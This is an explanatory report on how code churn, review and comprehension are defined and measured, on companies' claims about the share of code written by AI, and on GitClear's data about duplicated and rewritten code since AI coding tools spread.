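# Code churn and human comprehension as AI writes more of the world's software

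## What do code churn, code review and comprehension mean, and how are they measured?

Code churn is the share of newly written lines that somebody changes or deletes soon afterwards. In code review, a second person reads a change before it becomes part of the program. Comprehension is how far a person can correctly infer what code does and why. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) cites two studies of developers at work, which found that they spent about 70 percent and 58 percent of their time on comprehension.

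AI tools that write code from a typed instruction came into wide use from 2022 onwards. A developer can use them to add code without composing it, and faster than colleagues can read it. How we answer whether the people responsible for a program still know what is in it depends on how we define rewriting, reviewing and understanding.

### One small change

Suppose an online shop wants to stop charging for delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A developer writes ten lines of Python to do this, or describes the rule to an AI tool and accepts the ten lines it produces. The code sets the delivery fee for smaller orders at 5 euros for a parcel and 12 for a courier.

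```
 1  def parcel_fee(order):
 2      total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
 3      if total > 50:
 4          return 0
 5      return 5
 6  def courier_fee(order):
 7      total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
 8      if total > 50:
 9          return 0
10      return 12
```

She saves the lines as a commit, a recorded set of changes with a name, a date and a short message. She then opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes to be reviewed before they enter the shared codebase. A colleague looks at the diff, which shows the old lines against the new ones. The review is substantive if he writes at least one comment. If he approves without commenting, it is a silent approval, and nobody can tell from the approval alone whether he spent four seconds or an hour on the ten lines. She merges the pull request and the shop starts to use the code.

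Four days later a customer with an order of exactly 50 euros complains that he had to pay for delivery. Lines 3 and 8 test for "more than 50" where the shop had promised "50 or more", so the developer changes `>` to `>=` in both. A month after that, another developer tires of keeping one rule in two places and gives it a file of its own:

```
# fees.py
from rules import delivery_fee
def parcel_fee(order):
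    return delivery_fee(order, 5)
def courier_fee(order):
    return delivery_fee(order, 12)

# rules.py
def delivery_fee(order, price):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return price
```

Customers pay the same amount as they did the day before, so this second rewrite is a refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does.

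Lines 7 to 9 of the first version repeat lines 2 to 4, so the original commit contained a three-line clone, a block that repeats another block instead of reusing it. Because of the clone, one mistake needed two corrections. Two of the ten new lines changed within two weeks, so churn was 20 percent. The refactoring moved three lines to the new file unaltered, removed their three duplicates, changed two lines slightly and added three new ones.

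GitClear, a company that sells analysis of code repositories, sorts changes in roughly this way. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) sets out the categories for a study of 153 million changed lines. A moved line is one that a developer cuts from one place and pastes into another file or function, changing at most its indentation. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring and reuse, but they are a partial sign, since just three of the eleven line changes in the shop's refactoring were moves, and a refactoring that only renames things would contain none.

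GitClear's count of copied lines also leaves out some clones. It includes only identical lines that a developer commits to several files or functions within one commit or, in another version of GitClear's *Coding on Copilot*, within one day. If the developer had written the parcel rule first and copied it for couriers a week later, GitClear would have missed the copy. Harding and Kloster think they probably catch only a fraction of the total.

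### Why churn is ambiguous

Harding and Kloster describe churned code as "either incomplete or erroneous" when its author pushed it to the repository. The shop's `>` fits that description. But suppose the shop had set the threshold at 50 as a trial and lowered it to 40 after a week. The same two lines would have changed and churn would again have been 20 percent, though nobody had made a mistake. Or suppose the refactoring had come on day nine instead of in the fifth week. Six of the ten original lines would have changed or been removed inside the two-week window, and churn would have been 60 percent, even though the work left the code in better order. Line counts don't distinguish repair, experiment and healthy iteration, so someone has to read the commit messages or ask whoever made the change.

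Earlier researchers defined churn more broadly. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) defined it as the amount of change to a component over a period, whether the change was made to meet new requirements, speed up the code or fix bugs. They found that the raw amount predicted defects poorly, and proposed measures that relate it to the size of the component and the time over which the changes happened. O'Reilly's *Code Churn*, a book chapter on this research, describes a test that used the changes between the release of Windows Server 2003 and its first service pack to predict defects.

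The best evidence for treating churn as a warning sign comes from *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues, 2010). In Windows Vista, repeated changes to code within a short period were the strongest sign of a defect-prone component. Precision (the share of flagged components that were defect-prone) and recall (the share of defect-prone components that were flagged) were both well above 90 percent. This result concerns components under repeated change in one operating system, and it doesn't extend to every line that somebody edits ten days after writing it.

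The time window is a convention too. The vendor Hatica, in *code churn LOC*, uses a window of 21 days from the merge and calls 5 to 8 percent churn normal. If someone other than the original author replaces the line, Hatica also labels this "helping others". The same page defines overall churn as the final line count minus the initial line count, which gives zero for the shop's correction of two lines. GitClear starts the window earlier, when the author pushes the code, so as its definition is worded, a line she rewrites because her reviewer asked for it could count as churn. Harding and Kloster write "substantially revised" in one place and "updated" in another, and a one-character fix clearly satisfies only "updated".

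A churn figure therefore means little without the time window and counting rule used, and high churn can occur alongside a lot of lasting work. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises a January 2026 finding that heavy users of AI produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Some researchers don't use a fixed window and instead measure code survival, which is how long each merged line stays unmodified. They can then compare two groups of lines using a hazard ratio.

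### What reviewers want and what they find

Teams review code to catch defects and to ensure that at least one person besides the author knows what changed. In the 1970s, reviewers held a formal meeting and went through the code line by line. Today, review is mostly a quick, informal exchange in a software tool.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied modern code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Among the programmers, 44 percent named finding defects as their first motive for review, and only 8 percent named knowledge transfer. But all but one of the interviewees brought up learning, which the interview guide had no question about. One senior developer thought a review was not as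 good as it could have been if the reviewer learned nothing about that area of the code.

The comments did not match the motives. Only 78 of the 570, or 14 percent, were about defects. Of those, 65 concerned logical errors, usually simple ones such as a forgotten corner case, the same kind of error as the shop's `>`. Six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security. The largest group of comments, at 29 percent, suggested making the code tidier or more readable. In the second largest group, reviewers asked what a change was for and authors answered.

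Bacchelli and Bird concluded that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change. Interviewees also complained about time and scheduling, but the researchers could always trace those complaints to the effort of understanding. Survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Ninety-one percent said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers without that knowledge tend to focus on formatting and obvious bugs, or they talk to the author in person. These conversations happened in 20 to 40 percent of cases, and they help only if the author knows the answer.

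The study covered one company and one tool in 2012. It sampled comments only from threads with at least two, which excluded reviews approved without comment, so the share of defect comments applies only to reviews with discussion.

### What there is to understand

A person can understand what code does without understanding why its author built it that way, or how to change it safely. Anyone who reads Python can see that line 2 of the shop's code adds up the prices of the items, but not why it leaves out discount vouchers. The developer may have asked the sales department and left them out on purpose. She may never have thought of them, or an AI tool may have produced the most common way to add up a basket and she accepted it. If the shop later decides to give members free delivery from 30 euros, someone has to know where that rule belongs and what else will break.

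Wyrich defines comprehension as a person's deliberate attempt to infer the meaning of source code, together with the degree of success. He says a person may infer what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended, and can succeed at each to varying degrees. He also distinguishes comprehension, which belongs to a person, from comprehensibility, which is a quality of the code. For example, if no one on a team has read a piece of clear code, the code is comprehensible but no one on the team comprehends it.

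The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of what it means to know why a program is written as it is and how to change it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while they write, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, give a reason for each piece, and respond sensibly to a demand for change.

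Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group built the compiler, and a second set out to extend it with the full program text, long design notes and the first group's personal advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities that would have made the patches unnecessary. The first group spotted this at once and offered simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

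Naur drew his idea of program death from this. A program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible when someone requests a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur wrote that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". The compiler, and a second case about an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines, support a weaker claim, that documents were not enough for those particular teams. The stronger claim rests on a philosophical argument. To place a change well, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and Naur held that no list of criteria can capture that resemblance, any more than it can capture a face. One can doubt this argument and still accept the weaker claim, which is enough to suggest that a team is hard to replace.

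Naur saw building a program and building a theory of it as the same activity. When a developer accepts code from an AI tool, the code can exist before anyone has a theory of it.

The theory can be shared across a team. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a software system as three layers: its goals, its code, and the shared understanding of the people around it. Storey writes that no single person needs to understand everything, as long as the team together understands enough to change the system safely. She calls the erosion of this shared understanding cognitive debt.

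### Measuring comprehension

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they give people a task and look at the result. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts the tasks used in studies published up to March 2026. The table applies the main tasks to the shop's code.

| Task | Example | Number of studies | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
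| Fault finding | Find out why an order of exactly 50 euros pays for delivery | 9 | A reader can spot one slip and know little about the rest |
| Quiz | Say what `parcel_fee` returns for an order of 60 euros | 37 with questions about the code, 30 with predicting output | The score is only as good as the questions |
| Recall | Write the function down from memory | 7 | Remembering the text is not the same as knowing its purpose |
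| Self-rating | Say how well you understand the code | 2 on one's own understanding, 13 on how understandable the code is | People can be confident and wrong |

Wyrich illustrates the last row with a museum visitor who looks at a printed page of code for half a minute, says he understands it and walks on to the next picture.

Most comprehension experiments measure whether answers are correct, how long they took, or both. Combining the two into one score is risky. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) mentions a measure that divides the correctness score by the time. Someone who gets half the answers right in five minutes would score the same as someone who gets all of them right in ten, but a team choosing a reviewer would not consider them equal.

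Arvan and colleagues also tested how good the measures are. Five professional engineers ranked eight short Java methods by difficulty over three rounds of anonymous discussion. Then 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers compared 14 measures of the students' performance with the engineers' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The time students took to predict a method's output matched the ranking most closely, at 0.86. Their ratings of each method's difficulty scored 0.50, and the accuracy of their answers about surface features, such as whether a variable appears in a condition, scored −0.37. With only eight methods to compare, just the top five measures had statistically significant results. The study tested whether a measure ranks pieces of code correctly, which is slightly different from whether it shows that a given person has understood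 one of them. It also left out fault finding and modification, the tasks closest to a maintainer's job.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) reviewed 95 studies published between 1979 and 2019 and found that they rarely define what they measure. Sixty-seven mainly examined what affects comprehension, the other 28 examined what correlates with it, and none examined what comprehension itself affects. These studies therefore offer little direct evidence about what a team loses when it understands its code less well.

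Arvan and colleagues call every task-based measure a proxy, because it stands in for something that can't be observed directly. It is more useful to reserve the word for evidence that doesn't test anybody, such as the number of review comments, the length of a review, or the share of pull requests with an approval. Companies have plenty of these figures, but they are hard to interpret. A comment may be a sharp objection from someone who knows the file, a question from someone who is lost, or a remark about spacing from someone who didn't want to read further. The person who knows the code best may not comment at all. Review comments therefore show that a reviewer took part, but not that the reviewer could find a fault in the code.

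Suppose the developer who wrote the ten lines was on leave during the refactoring. When she returns, she looks for the delivery rule in `parcel_fee`, but it is no longer there. She understood the code she wrote, but it has since changed. Comprehension lag is the gap between the current system and what the people responsible for it can explain. Hers closes when she reads the new file, and the team as a whole may have had none, since her colleague knew about the change. Comprehension lag is a working term, not a standard metric. It has no agreed unit, and no tool reports it. Storey mentions a related term, "comprehension debt", for the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Estimating the lag would require asking the people in charge what selected parts of the current system do, why they are there and what a given change would break, then checking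 their answers against the code. The usual laboratory experiment is no substitute, because the lag concerns large systems that keep changing after people have learned them. Arvan and colleagues' students, for example, had at most 90 minutes with eight methods chosen to need no knowledge of the surrounding project.

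## How much code at large firms is now written by AI?

Several large software firms say AI writes most of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's share at 75 percent in April 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its own at over 80 percent in May. Estimates across many firms or public repositories are much lower, from about 25 to 42 percent.

The AI-authored share is the fraction of new code, commits or pull requests attributed to an AI tool. It gives a rough idea of how much code a team now has to learn by reading instead of writing. However, each firm chooses its own unit and attribution rule, and firms rarely state either publicly.

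### What the companies have said

| Firm and date | Figure | What counts as AI's work | Out of what | Who gave the figure | Did a person approve the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | Code that AI generated | All new code | Chief executive | Yes, engineers |
| Google, fall 2025 | 50% | Code that AI generated | All new code | Chief executive, looking back in April 2026 | Yes, engineers |
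| Google, April 2026 | 75% | Code that AI generated | All new code | Chief executive | Yes, engineers |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code "written by software" | Code in the repositories of some projects | Chief executive | Not stated |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Code that AI wrote | The whole company's code | Spokesperson | Not stated |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Code that Claude wrote | Merged code | The company | Merging alone doesn't tell |
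| Anthropic, May 2026 | "90%-plus" | Code that Claude wrote | The company's code | Chief financial officer | Not stated |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | 100% | Code that AI wrote | One researcher's own code | That researcher | Not stated |
| Snap, spring 2026 | More than 65% | Code that AI generated | New code | The company | Not stated |
| Meta, end of 2025 | 55% (target) | "Agent-assisted" changes | Engineers' code changes in some divisions | Internal goal | Not stated |
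| Meta, 2026 | 75% of the code of 65% of engineers (target) | Code that engineers write using AI | Code from one division | Internal goal | Not stated |

All three of Google's numbers come from the company itself. Pichai (2024) gave investors the first on an earnings call. The other two are from *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026), a post that promotes Google's cloud business and presents the company as the first customer for its own tools. Pichai doesn't say in either place whether "code" means characters, lines or changes.

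In April 2025 Pichai updated the 25 percent figure to more than 30 percent, and reporters described it as three different quantities. According to CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025), more than 30 percent of employees accepted code that AI suggested. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) gives the figure as more than 30 percent of all code and, one sentence later, as nearly one in three code changes. These quantities can differ widely. If 30 percent of employees each accepted one suggestion a month, the AI share of the code would be close to zero.

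Google's figures are also the only ones in the table that come with a claim of human approval. Pichai said in 2024 that engineers had reviewed and accepted the code, and in 2026 that they had approved it. The change in wording may be only stylistic, but an approval without comment would also fit the 2026 wording, and he does not say how many approvals came with a comment.

TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* limits Microsoft's figure of 20 to 30 percent to some projects, but other reports omit that limit. In a second TechSpot article, which compares a dozen firms, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refers to code inside the company's repositories. Taken literally, that means all the code Microsoft keeps there, old and new, whereas Google counts only new code. The phrase "written by software" is also imprecise, because programs were generating routine code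 from templates long before language models existed.

Estimates of the share of Anthropic's code written by AI vary. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, who heads the coding tool Claude Code, put it at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent. Cherny said that he had written no code by hand for over two months, and that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. At about the same time, Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said "90%-plus" on a podcast. These last two figures could both be correct, but Rao's did not come with a statement of what was being measured.

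The OpenAI entry comes from a post on X by a researcher who writes under the name Roon, and it covers only his own work.

Meta's entries are goals, and even as goals they aren't comparable with Google's 75 percent. According to MobileSyrup's *AI is generating most of Google’s code* (2026), the current goal is for 65 percent of engineers in one division to write 75 percent of their code using AI. Suppose the division has 100 engineers who each write 1,000 lines a month. If 65 of them exactly meet the goal and the other 35 use no AI, 48,750 of the 100,000 lines, or about 49 percent, are written using AI. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) nevertheless describes Meta as aiming for "similar levels" to Google's.

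Most of the other firms in TechSpot's comparison fall between these extremes. Airbnb reports 60 percent, DoorDash about two thirds, Robinhood around 50 percent, and the property broker Compass 30 to 40 percent of new code. The bank Chime claims that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29 to 84 percent in four months. A team can plausibly adopt a tool that fast, but if one accepted suggestion is enough to count a whole change as "assisted", the share can climb steeply while people still type most of the lines.

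Every figure came from the firm itself or one of its employees, and several of these firms sell AI coding tools. Nolan notes that people in the industry have reasons to talk up their own products. MobileSyrup, citing Business Insider, reports that AI goals at Google will count in performance reviews, which gives engineers there a reason to let the tool write lines they could have typed faster themselves. These incentives don't make the rise in Google's figure from 25 to 75 percent implausible, but the upward trend is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because all three data points come from the same speaker and describe the same thing in nearly the same words.

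### How a line gets its author

The text of a code file doesn't show whether a person typed it. Anyone estimating how much code AI wrote has to choose some other evidence to count, and each kind misses something.

The best-documented rule counts characters. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* defines the AI share for code completion, the feature that proposes the next few words or lines as a developer types, as

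accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + manually typed characters).

The formula ignores pasted characters. The ten lines that set the online shop's delivery fees have about 240 characters. If the developer accepts all of them as suggestions and then corrects `>` to `>=` in two places, she has typed two characters, and the AI share is 240 out of 242, or 99 percent. If she instead pastes the same ten lines from a chatbot in her browser and makes the same corrections, the formula counts only the two characters she typed, so the AI share is zero.

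In Google Research's chart, this measure rose to about 50 percent, twice the share Pichai gave for all new code in October 2024. A formula built for code completion also fits poorly with AI agents, which write and change whole files on their own after an instruction. Pichai wrote in April 2026 that Google was moving to working with such agents. It is unclear from his statements whether Google has changed its counting rule since 2024. If it has, part of the rise comes from that change.

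Tool logs can cover agents. The tool records each block it writes, and when the developer commits, a program compares that record with the committed lines. The firm then needs a rule for lines that a person has edited. The shop's developer changed two of the ten lines before committing. The AI share is 80 percent if one edited character makes a line hers, and 100 percent if a mostly unchanged line still counts as AI's. A log also misses code from tools that the firm hasn't connected to it, such as the chatbot in the browser.

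Many researchers work with public repositories and have no access to logs, so they look for commit trailers. A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, and some agents, including Claude Code, add one that names the tool as co-author. The trailer applies to the whole commit, even if the developer rewrote much of the code. Developers can also turn trailers off or delete them, and ordinary code completion doesn't add them. Counting trailers therefore gives a minimum for AI use, such as the 17 percent figure for open-source AI repositories.

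Labels are also used to identify AI-written pull requests. A person or a program tags the request as AI-written, or the request comes from an account that belongs to an agent. Labels are easy to count, but they force a yes-or-no answer on work that is often mixed. If an agent wrote the tests and a person wrote the function they check, somebody has to decide whether the whole request counts as AI-written.

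When AI-written code carries no trace of its origin, researchers have two ways left to estimate how much of it there is. One is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell AI-written code from human-written code by its style. A classifier will miss some AI-written code and wrongly flag some human-written code. Researchers can measure the second kind of error by running the classifier on code written before the AI tools existed. If it flags 10 percent of the functions from 2015, its error rate on that human-written code is 10 percent. The other way is to ask developers, who have to estimate from memory.

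### One month, three shares

The measured share of AI-written code depends as much on the unit counted as on the trace used to identify AI's work. Suppose the shop's team merges 20 pull requests in a month. An AI agent wrote five of them, which moved the product pages to a new version of a software library and added tests. People wrote the other fifteen by hand, making small changes to prices, taxes and delivery rules.

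| Unit | AI | People | AI-authored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% |
| Commits | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Pull requests | 5 | 15 | 25% |

All three shares are correct, and it is clear who wrote what. They differ because the agent's pull requests average 600 lines each, while those written by people average about 67. The order could reverse the next month. If the agent makes fifteen minor fixes of 20 lines each and people write five larger features totaling 900 lines, AI would account for 75 percent of the pull requests and 25 percent of the lines.

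Lines of code measure how much there is to read, while pull requests measure how often somebody has to make a decision about AI's work. One firm reported that AI came to write about 90 percent of its pull requests. Line counts are only a rough guide to what matters, because some lines are more important than others. In the first month, the 1,000 lines that people wrote contain nearly all the rules about what customers pay, and a mistake there does more harm than a mistake in a test.

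### Why 75 percent and 25 percent can both be right

Estimates from outside the big firms use several of these methods. GitClear attributes about a quarter of commits to AI. DX, which also sells analysis of developers' work, attributes roughly 27 percent of production code, the code that customers or staff use. Daniotti and colleagues ran a classifier on code from GitHub, the largest public host of code. Nolan gives their result, published in *Science* in January 2026, as about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and less in other countries. The highest figure comes from a survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Sonar's 1,149 respondents estimated AI's share of the code they contributed in 2025 at 42 percent on average.

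Three of the four figures fall within a few points of each other, but this may be partly luck, because one counts commits, one production code and one Python functions. The shop's month shows how widely results in such units can differ for the same work.

Sonar's figure is higher at least partly because the question covered code that AI had generated or "significantly assisted", so a function that a developer wrote with a lot of help counts in full. The respondents also included managers of developers. And if the average weights every respondent equally, someone who wrote 200 lines in the year affects it as much as someone who wrote 20,000.

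Most of the gap between Google's 75 percent and the cross-industry estimate can be explained without an error in either figure. Google has its own models and tools, and its management pushes their use, while an average across firms includes many that have none of these advantages. If ten firms produce equal amounts of new code, and AI writes 75 percent of it at one and 20 percent at each of the other nine, the average is 25.5 percent. The first firm's figure and the average are then both accurate, but neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

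Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Google's share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent a year later, so two accurate counts taken a year apart can differ by a factor of two. The *Science* study appeared three months before Pichai gave his 75 percent figure, and the code it examined is older still. When the share is rising this fast, a careful study that takes a year to publish will nearly always report a lower figure than a chief executive gives the week it appears.

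The reports on Microsoft also don't clearly distinguish new code from all code. Suppose a firm has 10 million lines that people wrote and adds 1 million in a year, of which AI writes 750,000. AI has then written 75 percent of the new code but just under 7 percent of all the code (750,000 of 11 million lines). A programmer there may still spend most of her day working in code that people wrote, even though AI now writes most of the new code.

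EconoTimes concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured, which seems right. The evidence indicates that by 2026 AI wrote a majority of new code at some of the firms that build or heavily promote AI coding tools. At other firms the share was probably roughly a quarter to two fifths, but that estimate is quite uncertain.

### What the share leaves out

In October 2026 Pichai himself called the percentage of code written by AI "meaningless", because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). He has a point, because the percentage depends mostly on the counting rule when, for example, a person writes the specification, an agent writes the code, the person rewrites a third of it and the agent then fixes the tests.

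Pichai offered other figures instead. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that the number of changelists, Google's term for submitted code changes, rose 30 percent in the four weeks after the company introduced Argon, its latest AI model, to its engineers. Rollbacks, which reverse submitted changes, fell by a third. If that refers to the number of rollbacks, the rate per change fell by nearly half, because there were also 30 percent more changes. If it refers to the rate, the number fell by only about 13 percent.

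Either would be good news for quality, though some faults take longer than four weeks to surface, and a team that fixes a bad change with another change has no rollback to report. Mint adds that the figures don't establish how much of the improvement is due to AI. At the end of the month Pichai gave investors similar figures. According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, the Chrome, Ads and Search teams had used Argon to ship 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors. It is again unclear what counts as an error.

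These measures are more useful to a company than the share of code written by AI, because they track how much work gets done and how often it goes wrong. They also show that engineers at Google have to keep up with about a third more changes than before, but they don't measure whether the engineers can explain those changes.

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how well developers understand it. Suppose one developer accepts ten lines from an AI tool for a shop's delivery rule, tests an order of exactly 50 euros, finds a fault, and asks the sales department whether vouchers should count towards the total. Another retypes the same ten lines from an old project and never runs them. The AI-written share is 100 percent for the first developer and zero for the second, but only the first could explain to a new colleague why the delivery rule is written as it is.

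## Has code become more duplicated and more often rewritten since AI tools spread?

Since AI tools spread, developers have copied more lines, moved fewer, and rewritten somewhat more of their recent code. The main evidence for all three trends is GitClear's counts of several hundred million changed lines. How much AI contributed is harder to say, because most of these counts compare one year with another, and much else changed at software firms between 2020 and 2026. Researchers using a stronger study design found that code in open-source projects became lastingly more complex after the projects adopted an AI editor, but they found no clear effect on duplication.

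### How GitClear labels a changed line

GitClear's software gives every changed line one label. Most of the online shop's ten lines count as added, and the three duplicates count as copied. The developer's change from `>` to `>=` counts as an update, which Harding and Kloster define as changing about three words of a line or fewer. Renaming `total` everywhere would count as find-and-replace, because the same word changes in at least three places. Moved and deleted lines have their own labels, and changes to spacing don't count. A line can be marked as churn in addition to its label.

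The labels don't record who or what wrote a line. The count of copied lines also misses a new function that does the same job as an old one but is written differently. Harding and Kloster didn't separate tests from the rest of the code, although they think the type of code probably affects how much copying they measure. Each label is reported as a share of the same total, so one share can fall just because another has grown.

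### 153 million lines, 2020 to 2023

About two thirds of the data for the January 2024 report came from private firms that share it with GitClear anonymously. The rest came from open-source projects, mostly run by Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
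| Churned | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

Churn here is measured as a share of all changed lines, including deleted and moved lines. As a share of added lines alone, churn rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 13 percent in 2023.

The drop in the row for moved lines overstates the decline in refactoring. According to the raw counts in Harding and Kloster's appendix, developers moved 9.04 million lines in both 2021 and 2023, and the share fell because everything else grew. The number of people committing code also grew, from 17,577 to 21,700, so the average person moved about 19 percent fewer lines in 2023 than in 2021 and copied about 47 percent more.

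The timing makes AI a better explanation for the rise in churn than for the decline in moved lines. Harding and Kloster assume that 5 to 10 percent of developers in 2022 and 30 percent in 2023 used GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant. Churn rose by 0.4 points in 2022 and by 1.5 points in 2023, when more developers used AI. The share of moved lines fell by 4.3 points in 2022 and by 3.6 points in 2023, so the larger fall came in the year with less AI use.

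Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but it is based on only four yearly values, and the figures for Copilot use are rough guesses. Almost anything that rose steadily over those years would correlate with churn nearly as strongly. For example, the number of repositories in GitClear's own sample correlates with churn at 0.94.

The number of repositories grew from 497 in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, which makes the years hard to compare. There were about 26 committers per repository in 2020 and 17 in 2023, so the newcomers were probably smaller projects. If developers in the old repositories kept moving 25 percent of their changed lines while those in the new ones moved 9 percent, the overall share would fall to 17 percent once the new repositories supplied half of all lines. That is almost exactly the 2023 figure, and nobody would have changed their habits.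 I doubt this explains the whole decline, but Harding and Kloster don't track the same repositories throughout, which would have settled the matter.

The report's most quoted claim was a forecast that churn would reach 7.1 percent in 2024, double its 2021 level. Harding and Kloster got this figure by asking an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the values for 2022 and 2023. Infinitely many quadratic curves pass through two points, and the model's answer is the straight line through them extended by a year.

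### 211 million lines, 2020 to 2024

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) added 2024 data to the series, bringing the total to 211 million lines. Most of those lines date from years that Harding and Kloster had already covered, so the new report extends their earlier report more than it confirms it.

In 2024, GitClear counted more copied lines than moved lines for the first time. A summary by Maric puts the copied share at 12.3 percent. Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, reports that the moved share fell below 10 percent, a drop of 44 percent in one year. GitClear also began counting blocks of at least five lines that duplicate adjacent code. These became eight times as frequent during 2024, according to *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) in LeadDev, a magazine for engineering managers.

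Bowley thinks AI is at least not helping, but points out that technology firms laid off many people over the same period. A team that has lost a third of its engineers but still has the same deadlines will probably put off refactoring whether or not it uses AI.

GitClear also has a commercial interest in alarming results. Visitors to its website have to give a business email address to read the full 2025 report, and GitClear uses these addresses to contact people about its products. In a note suggesting how to frame the research, GitClear (2025) claims that the research "proves the risk" of relying on AI assistants that only add code, but a comparison of years can't prove that. The conflict of interest gives more reason to doubt the interpretation than the counts, and Harding and Kloster published their yearly totals, so anyone can check that the number of moved lines barely changed.

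GitClear's slides for an October 2025 talk, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), give newer figures. Between 2022 and 2025 the copied share rose from 9.6 to 16.9 percent, the moved share fell from 20.6 to 6.9 percent, and churn rose from 3.3 to 5.1 percent. Churn in 2025 was still well below the 7.1 percent forecast for 2024. The slides put churn in 2022 at 3.3 percent, while the original report put it at 4.0 percent, so GitClear must have changed its sample or its way of counting. The increase in churn of about half within the slides' own series is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison between the two publications.

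### Heavy users and non-users in the same months

In 2025 GitClear began retrieving data on AI use directly from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so it could compare developers by how much they used AI instead of comparing years. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, Harding (2026) sorted 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025 by how much the developer used AI. A developer-week is one person's work in one week.

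| Average per week | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Durable change (GitClear's score) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Durable change in tests (same score) | 37 | 147 | 540 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Minutes colleagues spent reviewing | 133 | 416 | 482 |

GitClear's summary figures of nine times the churn and four to ten times the durable code come from this study. Regular users had about 4.2 times the output of non-users, so they churned a little over twice as much per unit of output. They also copied 4.1 times as many lines, roughly in proportion to their output.

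The result for copied lines counts against the idea that AI tools directly caused the rise in duplication since 2020. If they had, their heaviest users should copy more per unit of work. Harding's explanation is that these users are mostly experienced engineers who find and remove duplicates before anyone else sees them. He predicts that the result will change as less experienced developers adopt the tools, a prediction that later data can test.

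Harding gives three reasons besides AI for the gap in output. Senior engineers write more code than others and were among the first to adopt AI. Start-ups also adopted it early, and the median developer at a start-up produces 89 percent more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Finally, people turn to AI in weeks when they are prototyping or have few meetings, and they would write more in those weeks anyway. All three probably raise churn too, since someone prototyping a feature at a start-up writes a lot of code and throws a lot of it away.

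To remove some of these differences, Harding compared developers with themselves in the same week of 2024. The regular users' output had risen by about 25 percent, far less than fourfold. Even this may overstate AI's effect, because Harding chose the 2025 weeks for their heavy AI use, which favours busy weeks, but didn't choose the 2024 weeks for being busy. The 25 percent also combines commits and durable change, so it doesn't show how much of the ninefold gap in churn would remain in this comparison.

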